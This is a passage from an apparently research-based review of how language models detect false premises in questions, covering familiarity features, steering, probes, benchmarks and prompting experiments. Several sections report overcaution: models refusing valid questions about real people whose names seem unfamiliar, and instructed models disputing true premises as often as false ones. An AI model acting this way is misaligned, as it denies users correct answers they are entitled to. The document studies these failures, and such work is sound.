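Li and colleagues credit the explicit reasoning and the reward training, and suggest that these help with unfamiliar examples. But the model's training and test questions came from the same pipeline, and the researchers did not hold out any of the thirteen types. Training on twelve types and testing on the remaining one would show whether the ability transfers. Researchers could also classify the test questions without the photographs. Accuracy well above 50% would have to come from the wording or from how plausible the premise is in general, since the photograph determines whether the premise is true.

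## Tests of entity rarity and word association

Replacing a name to make a premise false can change the question in three ways. The new name may be unfamiliar, the names in the question may rarely appear together, and the relation the question assumes may be false. A detector could respond to any of these changes, but it checks the premise only if it responds to the false relation.

Four questions about founders show how three idealised detectors would differ.

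| Question | Premise | Flags unfamiliar names | Flags weakly associated names | Checks the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?" | True | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" | False | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| "When did Paul Shipman start the Redhook brewery?" | True | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| "When did Paul Shipman start the Deschutes brewery?" | False | Flags | Flags | Flags |

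The detector that flags unfamiliar names gets two of the four questions right. The one that flags weak associations gets all four right without information about who founded which company, provided it adjusts for how common each name is. The adjustment matters because Shipman seldom appears in text but often appears with Redhook when he does. If the detector only counted texts that mention both names, it would probably flag Shipman with Redhook but not Zuckerberg with Google, since many news articles mention both Zuckerberg and Google. Its results would then match those of the detector that flags unfamiliar names.

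Separating association from truth requires different questions, some with false premises about closely associated names, such as "When did Tim Cook start Apple?", and some with true premises about weakly associated things, such as the question about Einstein's refrigerator patent.

### Features for known and unknown names

The evidence that models detect unfamiliar names comes largely from their internal activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

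The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. They then chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four entity types.

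The unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". It could therefore help detect one kind of false premise, in which the name itself looks wrong. For example, "Who directed 20 Angry Men?" assumes that a film of that name exists.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect refusal by adding each one to the activations of the chat version of the model while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for every type of entity, while adding the known-entity feature lowered it slightly. With the known-entity feature added, the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it would otherwise have refused.

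Adding the unknown-entity feature also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, but this is only one printed example. The refusal rate of nearly 100% comes from questions about unknown entities, some of which the model refused even without the added feature. The researchers also added a vector about twice as large as the model's activations, so the results show what the feature can do when exaggerated. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the feature's direction, which is better evidence of the feature's ordinary role. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

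### Steering familiarity in a newer model

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Gemma-4-12B with three groups of 42 Polish athletes: well-known, obscure and invented. When asked in Polish who each athlete was, the model refused to answer for about 24% (ten) of the well-known ones. Another analysis in the paper counts seven refusals in this group. These were mostly for athletes whom the model's activations marked as less familiar, with an AUROC of 0.955. A model that refuses when a name seems unfamiliar can therefore fail to answer valid questions about real people.

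Brzezinka subtracted the average activations for the obscure and invented athletes from those for the well-known ones to get a "familiarity direction". Adding or subtracting this direction at a single layer changed the refusal rates.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards "familiar" | Towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

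When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist.

Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal in Polish. But at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they garbled every answer, so they could hardly have produced a coherent refusal. This shows that adding an arbitrary direction of that size does not cause refusal, though as Brzezinka acknowledges, other meaningful directions might also cause it.

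In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, fictional entities and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. Steering with one of these directions also changed how often the model abstained on the other kinds of question. Some of the effect of a "familiarity" direction could therefore come from a general reluctance to answer. However, Brzezinka also computed a direction from the difference between refused and answered questions about unfamiliar athletes. It had little in common with the familiarity direction and did not make the model refuse questions about well-known athletes.

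For fictional entities, Itai and colleagues used matched pairs of questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. Directions computed from 64 such pairs changed abstention more than directions computed from questions with different sources. This supports matching, but the test questions were also matched pairs, which may have favoured the directions computed from pairs. None of the questions credited a real novel to the wrong author.

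Surface cues also help distinguish familiar names from invented ones. Brzezinka made a second dataset of 1,200 real entities and 240 invented ones, with names of similar token length. A classifier given only the spelling of each name distinguished real from invented entities with an AUROC of up to 0.786. Probes on the activations of four models scored between 0.859 and 0.934 on the same task. The activations evidently contain information beyond spelling, but the probes beat the spelling baseline by only 0.07 to 0.15.

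A model's refusal rate also does not show how well its activations distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people in the dataset, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. The other three models never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though probes could separate real entities from invented ones using their activations. Whether a model refuses to answer about an unfamiliar entity depends on its training as well as on what its activations contain.

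### Countries in matched questions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports tests that keep the form of the question fixed and change the entity. Each group of items about capitals contains a country with its correct capital, the same country with a wrong one, and a real but obscure country, such as Nauru or the Comoros, about which the model is unreliable. The table shows how well the obscure countries could be identified from an internal score and from a measure of the model's uncertainty in its output. The internal score combines 16 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma and comes from a probe for Qwen.

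| Model | Relation | Groups | Internal score (AUROC) | Output confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B-it | Capitals | 59 | 0.978 | 0.552 |
| Gemma 2 2B-it | Official languages | 28 | 0.931 | 0.418 |
| Gemma 2 2B-it | Currencies | 28 | 1.000 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Capitals | 59 | 0.802 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Official languages | 28 | 0.870 | 0.452 |

Question wording cannot explain these results, because it is the same for familiar and obscure countries. Output confidence is close to useless here, but it separated invented countries from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90 in another test on Gemma 2 2B-it. The model's confidence apparently drops for names absent from its training data but stays high for real countries about which it learned little.

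The obscure countries were chosen for their low prominence, so the internal score might simply track how often a country appears in text. A test on 30 groups matched by population still gave an AUROC of 0.96, although the paper's measure of prominence could no longer predict which country in these groups was obscure. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but population is a rough guide to how often people write about a country. Iceland, for example, has fewer people than the Comoros but surely appears in far more English text.

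The items with wrong answers matter more for premise checking. The paper used a separate "truth" score to distinguish them from the correct ones. This score was unreliable for currencies, even though the internal score identified obscure countries perfectly for that same relation. Gemma's activations could therefore show very clearly that a country was unfamiliar but be a poor guide to whether a familiar country's currency was right.

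"When did Zuckerberg start Google?" presents the same difficulty because both names are familiar. To catch the false premise, a model has to retrieve who founded Google and compare that with the founder named in the question.

### When a familiar association is wrong

Familiar names can also hide an error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied models' answers rather than the premises of questions, but their experiment separates unfamiliarity from misleading association. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The answer "Chicago" is wrong but reflects a real and strong association, since Obama lived there for years.

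The researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated error otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Methods for detecting wrong answers separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for LLaMA, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Similarly, a model trained to refuse on unassociated errors did so for 82% of them, while one trained on associated errors refused only 33%. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, correctly or not.

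Associated errors made up about 29% of LLaMA's mistakes about the most popular subjects, but about 1% of its mistakes about the least popular. For the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular, the figures were 1% and 94%. A detector test that used mostly obscure or invented names would therefore include few associated errors.

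If the same holds for premises, "Which Chicago hospital was Obama born in?" should be harder for a model to reject than the same question about a city with no link to him. But a model might process a false claim in a question differently from a false answer it generates, which Cheang and colleagues did not test.

### False premises at different distances from the truth

Zhu and colleagues' KG-FPQ dataset comes closer to testing association within a premise because it uses six kinds of substitute for the true object. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the questions from facts in a database. A substitute could be linked to the subject by at most five steps in the database. It could also share the true object's type (another city, say) or fill the same relation for someone else (a place where another person died).

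The questions came in two formats, yes-or-no ("Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?") and open ("Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?"). The averages below are for questions about art and cover the eight open-weight models that answered both formats. They can be calculated from the individual scores Zhu and colleagues report.

| Substitute for the true object | Yes-or-no, eight models | Open, eight models | Yes-or-no, GPT-4 |
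|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to subject, same type | 66% | 48% | 87% |
| Linked to subject, different type | 81% | 48% | 96% |
| Not linked, same relation | 71% | 49% | 96% |
| Not linked, same type | 75% | 53% | 98% |
| Not linked, different type | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Not linked, different relation | 85% | 55% | 99% |

On yes-or-no questions, models rejected a substitute more often when it was less similar to the true object or less related to the subject. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points higher when the substitute was of a different type from the true object. For most models, accuracy also rose with the number of steps between the subject and the substitute. GPT-4 struggled mainly with substitutes that were linked to the subject and of the same type as the true object. Its error rate was 13% on these and 1% to 4% on the others.

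However, only the open questions assume something false, and on those, premises with a substitute of the wrong type were barely easier to reject than premises with one of the right type. When the substitutes had links to the subject, Llama3-8B even did worse on the wrong type, at 56% compared with 64% on the right type. Removing the link still helped by 5 to 7 points on average.

The results on open answers give only modest support to the idea that models reject false premises because the words seem unrelated. If models relied heavily on that cue, absurd substitutes should have been much easier to reject. An automatic judge scored the open answers and agreed with human labels 93% of the time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

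Partial knowledge could also produce the pattern on yes-or-no questions. A model that remembers only that Lennon died in an American city can rule out the *Mona Lisa* and Liverpool, but not Chicago. Zhu and colleagues tried to control for missing knowledge by asking a false question only if the model had said "Yes" to the true version. A model that tends to say "Yes" passes this check without knowing the fact. The check also removes every true question that a model wrongly rejected, so the data cannot show whether models dispute true premises that sound unlikely.

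### Rare names and false premises together

Daswani and colleagues designed their matched pairs to test false premises involving things people seldom ask about. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly judged 60% of the questions built from single Wikidata facts, 67% of the questions that combine several facts, and 74% of an existing collection of natural questions. Llama-2-70B, which flagged nearly every question, scored about 50% on all three sets.

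Daswani and colleagues conclude that false premises are harder to detect in questions about obscure things. GPT-4's scores fit that conclusion, but the natural questions also differ from the others in wording, subject and source, so the 7-to-14-point gap cannot be attributed to rarity alone. Missing knowledge seems to be part of the problem. With search results in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 77% and 76% on samples of 120 pairs from the two sets, about 12.5 points better than with examples alone. The wording of the task may also contribute. When GPT-4 simply answered the single-fact questions, two of the researchers judged 89% of a sample of 100 replies acceptable, whereas it scored 60% when asked whether a question contained a false assumption.

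The pairs were not matched for rarity either. For the single-fact questions, the program chose a substitute that shared several recorded properties with the original, such as occupation and birthplace. People with fuller database entries have more properties that can match, so the substitutes may tend to be better known than the people they replace. If so, a detector that flagged rare names would do worse than chance on these pairs.

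Newer datasets focus on unfamiliar names. *PhantomBench* (2026) builds plausible terms and names by recombining parts of existing ones, discards any that occur in a very large collection of web text, and tests whether models abstain when asked about the rest. These items are all unfamiliar by design, so a model can do well on them by abstaining whenever a term or name is unfamiliar.

No published study seems to have asked models about both familiar and rare entities with both true and false premises. The matched country tests have no wrong answers about obscure countries, and the steering experiments have no false claims about known people. True premises about rare entities would be the hardest to assemble, because the model has to know the facts. LLaMA-3-8B correctly completed only 5% of Cheang and colleagues' sentences about the least popular subjects. At that rate, an experimenter would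 have to screen about 2,000 facts to find 100 that the model knows.

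## What hidden-state probes detect and whether it transfers

As the entity tests showed, a model's activations can indicate whether a name is real or invented, even when the model never refuses to answer. They might similarly contain evidence of a false premise even when the model's reply shows no sign of it. But activations also encode the question's wording, so a probe can learn the same surface cues as a text classifier.

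### How a probe learns

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. After the model has processed the whole prompt but before it generates anything, its state consists of 2,048 numbers, called activations, at each of 29 layers. The study fits a separate probe at each layer by compressing the 2,048 activations into 16 combinations and fitting a logistic regression, which gives each combination a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It trains each probe on four fifths of the questions, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has served as the test set. High accuracy shows that the label can be read from the activations but, as the study notes, does not show whether the model uses that information.

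A simpler probe uses a difference-of-means direction, which is the average activations for false-premise questions minus the average for true-premise questions. Brzezinka's familiarity direction was of this kind. The probe scores a new question by how far its activations point in that direction. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), for example, the direction would be (2, 0), and the score would depend only on the first activation. Logistic regression is more flexible because it adjusts its weights to best separate the training questions, but that also lets it fit chance patterns in a small sample.

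Neither method identifies why the two groups differ. If every false-premise question in training opened with "Why", the difference between the averages would include whatever the activations encode about that opening.

An in-domain test uses new questions from the same dataset as the training questions, so both sets usually share cues. A transfer test uses questions from a different dataset, which removes only the cues that the two datasets don't share. For example, in *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to recognise Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the prompts for lies began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

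### Scores on SelfAware and CREPE

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested probes on five models, using both SelfAware's unanswerable questions and CREPE's false-premise questions. The scores are AUROCs.

| Training and test | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware, logistic probe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CREPE, logistic probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
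| CREPE, difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Trained on SelfAware, tested on CREPE | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The near-perfect scores on SelfAware are weak evidence that the probes detect false premises, since individual words already separate its two groups with an AUROC of 0.87. On CREPE, where the bag-of-words score is 0.59, the probes lost most of their advantage over guessing. Difference-of-means directions did better there than logistic regression, perhaps because logistic regression overfit its thousands of weights to a few hundred training questions.

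One of the paper's controls rules out the possibility that the probe gets its SelfAware scores by detecting whether the model knows the answer. The probe trained only on unanswerable questions and on answerable ones that the model got right, but it still separated the answerable questions that the model got wrong from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. The probe could still be detecting style, because all the answerable questions came from the same three question-answering datasets, whether or not the model could answer them.

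On CREPE, the in-domain probes did better than any signal in the models' outputs. Classifiers that used the models' confidence in their answers scored 0.50 to 0.58. Probes trained on SelfAware did about as well on CREPE as asking the model whether the premise was false, which gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four of the models. The probe scores have about the same margin of error as the bag-of-words score, so a transfer score of 0.65 is not clearly higher than that score. All five models received the same questions, so their similar scores are not independent confirmations.

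Even the in-domain signal on CREPE is weak in practice. The paper's cut-off was meant to let through at most 15% of false-premise questions. On the test questions, it let through 7% to 9% of those but only 9% to 27% of the sound questions, a false-challenge rate of at least 73%.

A further test asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about prominent real countries and invented ones. The probe trained on SelfAware separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76. Both groups used the same question template, so the probe must have responded to the names. Perhaps invented countries and philosophical questions both leave the model without a specific fact to recall. A probe that detected this would be of little use on false premises about familiar names. A probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware, compared with 0.98 for an in-domain probe, so whatever distinguishes invented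 countries from real ones accounts for little of the in-domain score.

### What a lower score means

The drop from SelfAware to CREPE doesn't necessarily mean that models represent false premises poorly. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score achievable using only a chosen set of simple inputs, such as the words of a question. The ceiling is the best score achievable using everything the model receives. The probe's share of the gap between them is (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

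Garg tested this on small transformers that estimated an effect by combining the results of simulated studies. When the data changed to a noisier kind, the probe's R² (the share of variation it could predict) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after, so its lower R² reflected less informative data. Garg also reanalysed four well-known claims about what language models represent, including truth and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

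A rough version of this calculation for CREPE uses 0.59 as the floor and 0.71 as the probe's score. With a ceiling of 1.0, the probe covers 29% of the gap between floor and ceiling. But some of CREPE's labels are debatable, so no detector could reach 1.0. With a ceiling of 0.85, the share is 46%. On SelfAware, a floor of 0.87, a probe score of 0.98 and a ceiling of 1.0 give a share of 85%. A stronger text classifier could raise that floor, and at 0.95 the share would fall to 60%. Neither the true ceilings nor the best possible text-only scores are known, so these shares can't show which dataset gives better evidence of an internal signal.

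### Sparse-autoencoder features

If a model had a general signal for questions it cannot answer, a single sparse autoencoder feature might capture it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a feature in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features. The researchers took 2,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying passage, and searched for individual features whose values predicted whether a question was answerable. They fitted a scale and an offset to each of the best features, and trained ordinary linear probes on the full activations for comparison.

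On new SQuAD questions, the best features reached an accuracy of about 80% and the linear probes about 90%. Heindrich and colleagues then tested both on four other datasets:

- passages and questions in the style of SQuAD;
- yes-or-no questions about passages, with unanswerable ones made by pairing questions with similar but wrong passages;
- equations, some of which asked about a variable that had no value;
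- questions about the age of a person, who was either a famous actor or had a randomly generated name.

Heindrich and colleagues plot the transfer scores without tabulating them, so the comparisons here are qualitative. In the later of the two layers they examined, several features and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the linear probe on the SQuAD-style questions. The linear probe did badly on the questions about actors, where some features did considerably better. The features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. Starting from the yes-or-no dataset instead of SQuAD could make transfer considerably worse.

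Each dataset had at least one feature that predicted its labels with more than 80% accuracy, but these were generally not the features that the SQuAD search had found. Combinations of several features scored higher on SQuAD but transferred no better than the best single feature. Heindrich and colleagues also trained the linear probes on ten different samples of SQuAD. The probes pointed in similar directions, but their scores on other datasets varied strongly. One successful transfer could therefore depend partly on which questions were in the training sample.

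Five rewordings of the instructions around the SQuAD passages made little difference to either method, so the results do not depend on one particular prompt. The passages and questions still came from the same source, however, and none of the datasets was designed to test false premises. The questions about actors come closest to the entity tests, because only the name differs between the two groups. The linear probe transferred poorly to these questions, which suggests that the signal for an answer missing from the passage is at least partly different from the signal for an unfamiliar name.

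### Directions learned from reading comprehension

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, got more consistent transfer from difference-of-means directions. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT and four datasets in which a passage may or may not answer a question. For each dataset, they computed a direction at every layer and at several positions just after the prompt. They added each direction to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the model starting to write "unanswerable". The selected directions all came from near the middle of the model.

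In the version published in 2026, Lavi and colleagues give the macro-F1 score for every combination of training and test dataset. The table shows averages of these scores.

| Method | Llama: same dataset | Llama: other datasets | Gemma: same dataset | Gemma: other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 87 | 66 | 88 | 69 |
| Direction, original cut-off | 84 | 69 | 82 | 73 |
| Direction, new cut-off | 84 | 82 | 82 | 79 |

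The directions separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best cut-off varied. Choosing a new cut-off with labelled examples from the test dataset's source recovered most of the loss. The logistic probe did not get a new cut-off, so the 10-to-16-point advantage in the bottom row does not come from a fair comparison of the two methods. AUROC would have been fairer because it does not depend on a cut-off.

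Lavi and colleagues also tested the directions, with new cut-offs, on SelfAware (F1 of 71.3 to 78.7) and CREPE (59.1 to 61.9). The 2025 version does not state which model produced these scores, how many questions of each kind the tests used, or whether F1 is for the flagged questions alone or averaged over both labels. These details matter because a detector that flags everything can get a respectable F1. It has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of questions that should be flagged, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Its macro-F1 is half that, because its F1 for the other label is zero.

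| Test set | Flag everything, F1 for flagged questions | Flag everything, macro-F1 | Toss a coin, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SelfAware, 31% unanswerable | 47 | 23 | 48 |
| CREPE test set, 25% false premises | 40 | 20 | 47 |
| Either dataset, sampled half and half | 67 | 33 | 50 |

The SelfAware scores beat all of these baselines. The CREPE scores beat most of them, but flagging every question would have scored higher if the test had equal numbers of each kind and F1 was calculated only for the questions that should be flagged. Macro-F1 seems more likely, since Lavi and colleagues used it to summarise their main results. The directions would then have scored 9 to 15 points above a coin toss on CREPE. If the detectors' scores also follow normal distributions and the two error rates are equal, these results correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.63 to 0.72, close to the 0.65 to 0.70 that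 *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports for transfer from SelfAware to CREPE.

Adding the directions strongly enough made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. Lavi and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on abstention, using a prompt that told the model when to write "unanswerable", so the directions may capture a tendency to abstain as well as whatever triggers it. Such a direction could give some false-premise questions high scores without indicating that the premise is the reason.

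Du and Hu report that a single linear direction separates answerable questions from structurally unanswerable ones, such as computing cot(−540°), in models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, so such directions are not confined to small models. However, the unanswerable questions break formal rules of mathematics or programming, whereas rejecting the Zuckerberg question requires knowing a fact about the world.

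### Attention heads and templated questions

Earlier work looked for the parts of a model that cause it to accept a false premise. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information from one word of the prompt to another, in Llama-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their questions came from four templates about films and four about prizes. The film templates included "Why was the film MOVIE released in YEAR?" and "Who are the main characters in the YEAR film MOVIE?", each filled in with a wrong year.

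To measure a head's influence, Yuan and colleagues replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and recorded the head's output. They then reran the original question with that output swapped in and the other heads held fixed, and measured how much the model's score for the correct fact changed. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the model, had far more influence than the rest. The heads they examined more closely attended mainly to nearby words, which could keep them from connecting the wrong year with the film.

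Yuan and colleagues then set the output of the most influential attention heads to zero at the words that stated the false detail. They suppressed 5 heads in the 7B model and 15 or 20 in the 13B model, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the true fact. On film questions, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 77.7% for the 7B model and from 24.3% to 59.0% for the 13B model. On prize questions, it rose from 14.4% to 38.6% for the 7B model and from 4.8% to 24.3% for the 13B model. Suppressing randomly chosen heads did not help on film questions.

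In the 7B model, heads found with any of the prize templates transferred well to film questions, raising accuracy to about 77%. In the 13B model, transfer depended on how the film question was worded. Heads found with three of the four prize templates raised accuracy to between 64% and 82% when the question said a film was "released in" a year. With the same heads, accuracy was only 2% to 12% when the year came directly before "film". Yuan and colleagues describe the mechanism as relatively general, but this result suggests that some of the heads' effect depended on how the question stated the false detail.

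The film questions all contain a wrong year, and so does the printed example of a prize question. Transfer between the two datasets could therefore come from heads that process dates. The study included no true-premise questions. It also did not test untemplated questions, so it does not show whether the same heads matter for false premises that people express in their own words. More fundamentally, the intervention requires someone to mark the false detail in advance, so it cannot identify false premises.

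### A shared signal or shared cues

Probes and directions trained on other kinds of unanswerable question score roughly 0.63 to 0.72 on CREPE. This could mean that models have a moderate, general signal for flawed questions, or that the datasets share cues. For example, SelfAware's answerable questions mostly ask for a specific fact, while many of its unanswerable ones are broad or speculative. If broader questions on CREPE's forum more often had false premises, a probe that had only learned to recognise broad questions would transfer without detecting false premises.

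The variety of the training data is evidence for a shared signal. Lavi and colleagues' directions, which came from questions with passages, and the directions from SelfAware's philosophical questions both transferred to CREPE, although the two sets of questions look quite different. The results with invented countries also show that transfer can happen when the wording of the question gives no clue, at least in Gemma 2 2B. But those results may depend on unfamiliar names, and CREPE's questions are mostly about familiar things.

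Evidence from another task suggests that both explanations could be partly right. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query calls for, then tested them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Joint accuracy fell from 94.0% on the ordinary test to 60.5% for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 83.3% to 38.6% for a bag-of-words classifier. The probe evidently had information that the word counts lacked. Its drop in accuracy may mean that it also relied on some of the same cues, although the misleading queries could have been harder for other reasons.

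The bag-of-words score of 0.59 on CREPE doesn't show whether surface cues explain the probes' transfer, because that classifier was trained on CREPE itself. The missing control is a text-only classifier trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE, as the probes were. If it also scored about 0.65, shared cues would be enough to explain the transfer, but if it scored about 0.50, cues of the kind it can detect could not explain it. The control should include a small sentence encoder as well as word counts, since a cue such as how broad a question is may not depend on any particular word. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports no such baseline, and neither do Lavi and colleagues.

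A signal that survived this control might still reflect unfamiliarity or the model's general tendency to abstain. Testing the same probes, without retraining, on matched pairs with familiar names would show whether the probes detect false premises.

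## How models answer when only the premise or only the wording changes

Researchers also test models' replies for sensitivity and invariance, because a probe's score does not show how a model will reply to a user. A model that checks premises should object to "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" but answer "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?" (sensitivity). It should still object when the first question is reworded as a request for "one line for my slides on the year Zuckerberg started Google" (invariance).

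A model that objects to every question passes the invariance test, where only the wording changes, but fails the sensitivity test, where only the premise changes. A model that objects only to questions in a familiar form fails the invariance test but could pass the sensitivity test.

### Telling models to look for false assumptions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* approximates a sensitivity test with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE, none of which were used to train the probe. The questions are not matched pairs, so the two groups may differ in more than the truth of their premises.

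Some prompts included an instruction to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering. A program counted only explicit denials of a premise as objections. Without the instruction, neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B objected to anything. But they had little room for a correction, because the ordinary prompt specified an answer in a few words and replies were limited to 24 tokens.

The table shows how often the models objected when the instruction came with every question, with a random 35%, or with the roughly 35% that a probe rated most suspicious.

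| Questions with the instruction | Llama: false premises disputed | Llama: sound premises disputed | Qwen: false premises disputed | Qwen: sound premises disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

When every question came with the instruction, Qwen disputed sound premises as often as false ones. Llama did slightly better, disputing false premises more often by 17 points, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Both models denied true statements, such as that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The prompt made the models much more willing to object, but it didn't make them good at judging when to do so, as with GPT-3's false challenges on FalseQA.

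Using the probe to choose which questions got the instruction sharply reduced false challenges, but the models also missed more false premises. With equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, the precision of the challenges rose from 56% to 75% for Llama and from 49% to 72% for Qwen, well short of the rough tripling the paper claims. At CREPE's natural rate of one false premise in four questions, half of Llama's challenges would still be to sound questions, even with the probe.

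The random selection shows that the improvement depended on which questions the probe selected, not just on using the instruction less often. The probe may still have relied on surface cues. Using a bag-of-words classifier to select the questions would show how much of the improvement such cues can produce.

Objecting also helps only if the correction is right. The paper used a language-inference program to compare the replies with CREPE's reference corrections. When every question came with the instruction, the program accepted 47% of Llama's replies to false-premise questions and 61% of Qwen's. It accepted 53% of Llama's explicit objections. Some of the rejected replies were confidently wrong, while others may have been correct paraphrases that the program failed to recognise.

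Qwen's 61% is surprising for a model that could not separate the two kinds of question. Perhaps Qwen often identifies the real error in a false-premise question but also reports errors in questions that have none. In that case, it has much of the necessary knowledge but cannot tell when an objection is warranted. The program may also have been too lenient, which researchers could check by having it score replies against corrections for other questions.

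### Changing how a question presupposes something false

Sieker and colleagues built a German dataset, FLEX, to test invariance. Every prompt assumes that a party leader did something at another party's conference. They combined 23 words or constructions that introduce a presupposition, three sentence frames, two levels of plausibility and eight pairings of parties, for a total of 1,104 prompts. Each model answered every prompt three times.

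GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84.1% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 15.6% and Mistral-7B in 2.4%. (The paper's text gives Llama's rate as 50.05%, but its table gives 15.55%, and only the table's figure makes the three categories of reply add up to 100%.) Mistral accepted the false claim in 91.5% of its replies, so they varied too little to be worth analysing further.

The next table gives the rejection rates under different conditions. Cramér's V measures how strongly a condition is associated with the type of reply, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

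| What changed | GPT-4o rejected | GPT-4o, V | Llama-3-8B rejected | Llama-3-8B, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame: plain question, negation or "possibly" | 83–85% | 0.02 | 9–21% | 0.13 |
| Type of word that introduces the presupposition | 74–90% | 0.14 | 3–22% | 0.13 |
| Activity: likely or unlikely | 74% or 94% | 0.29 | 11% or 20% | 0.16 |
| Distance between the parties | 70–92% | 0.18 | 12–19% | 0.07 |

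Only the first two rows show the effect of wording. The sentence frame barely affected GPT-4o, while Llama rejected 20.5% of presuppositions in plain questions and 9.4% in questions with a word such as "possibly". GPT-4o's lowest rejection rate in the second row was for possessives. This rate probably comes from a single construction and 48 prompts, and it reflects vague replies more than replies that accepted the false claim. GPT-4o accepted the claim in 5.6% of its replies to possessives, compared with 10.0% overall.

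The other two conditions change the false claim itself. Giving a speech was a likely activity, and singing karaoke or performing a magic show was an unlikely one. GPT-4o rejected the unlikely claims much more often. As with the absurd substitutes in KG-FPQ, this could mean that it relied on word association or that gross errors are easier to catch. The results for party pairings are ambiguous in the same way, because a guest appearance is more plausible between two parties of the left than between the left and the far right.

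The statistical tests overstate how certain these differences are because they treat all 3,312 of a model's replies as independent, although each prompt produced three. The sizes of the differences are a better guide than the significance levels.

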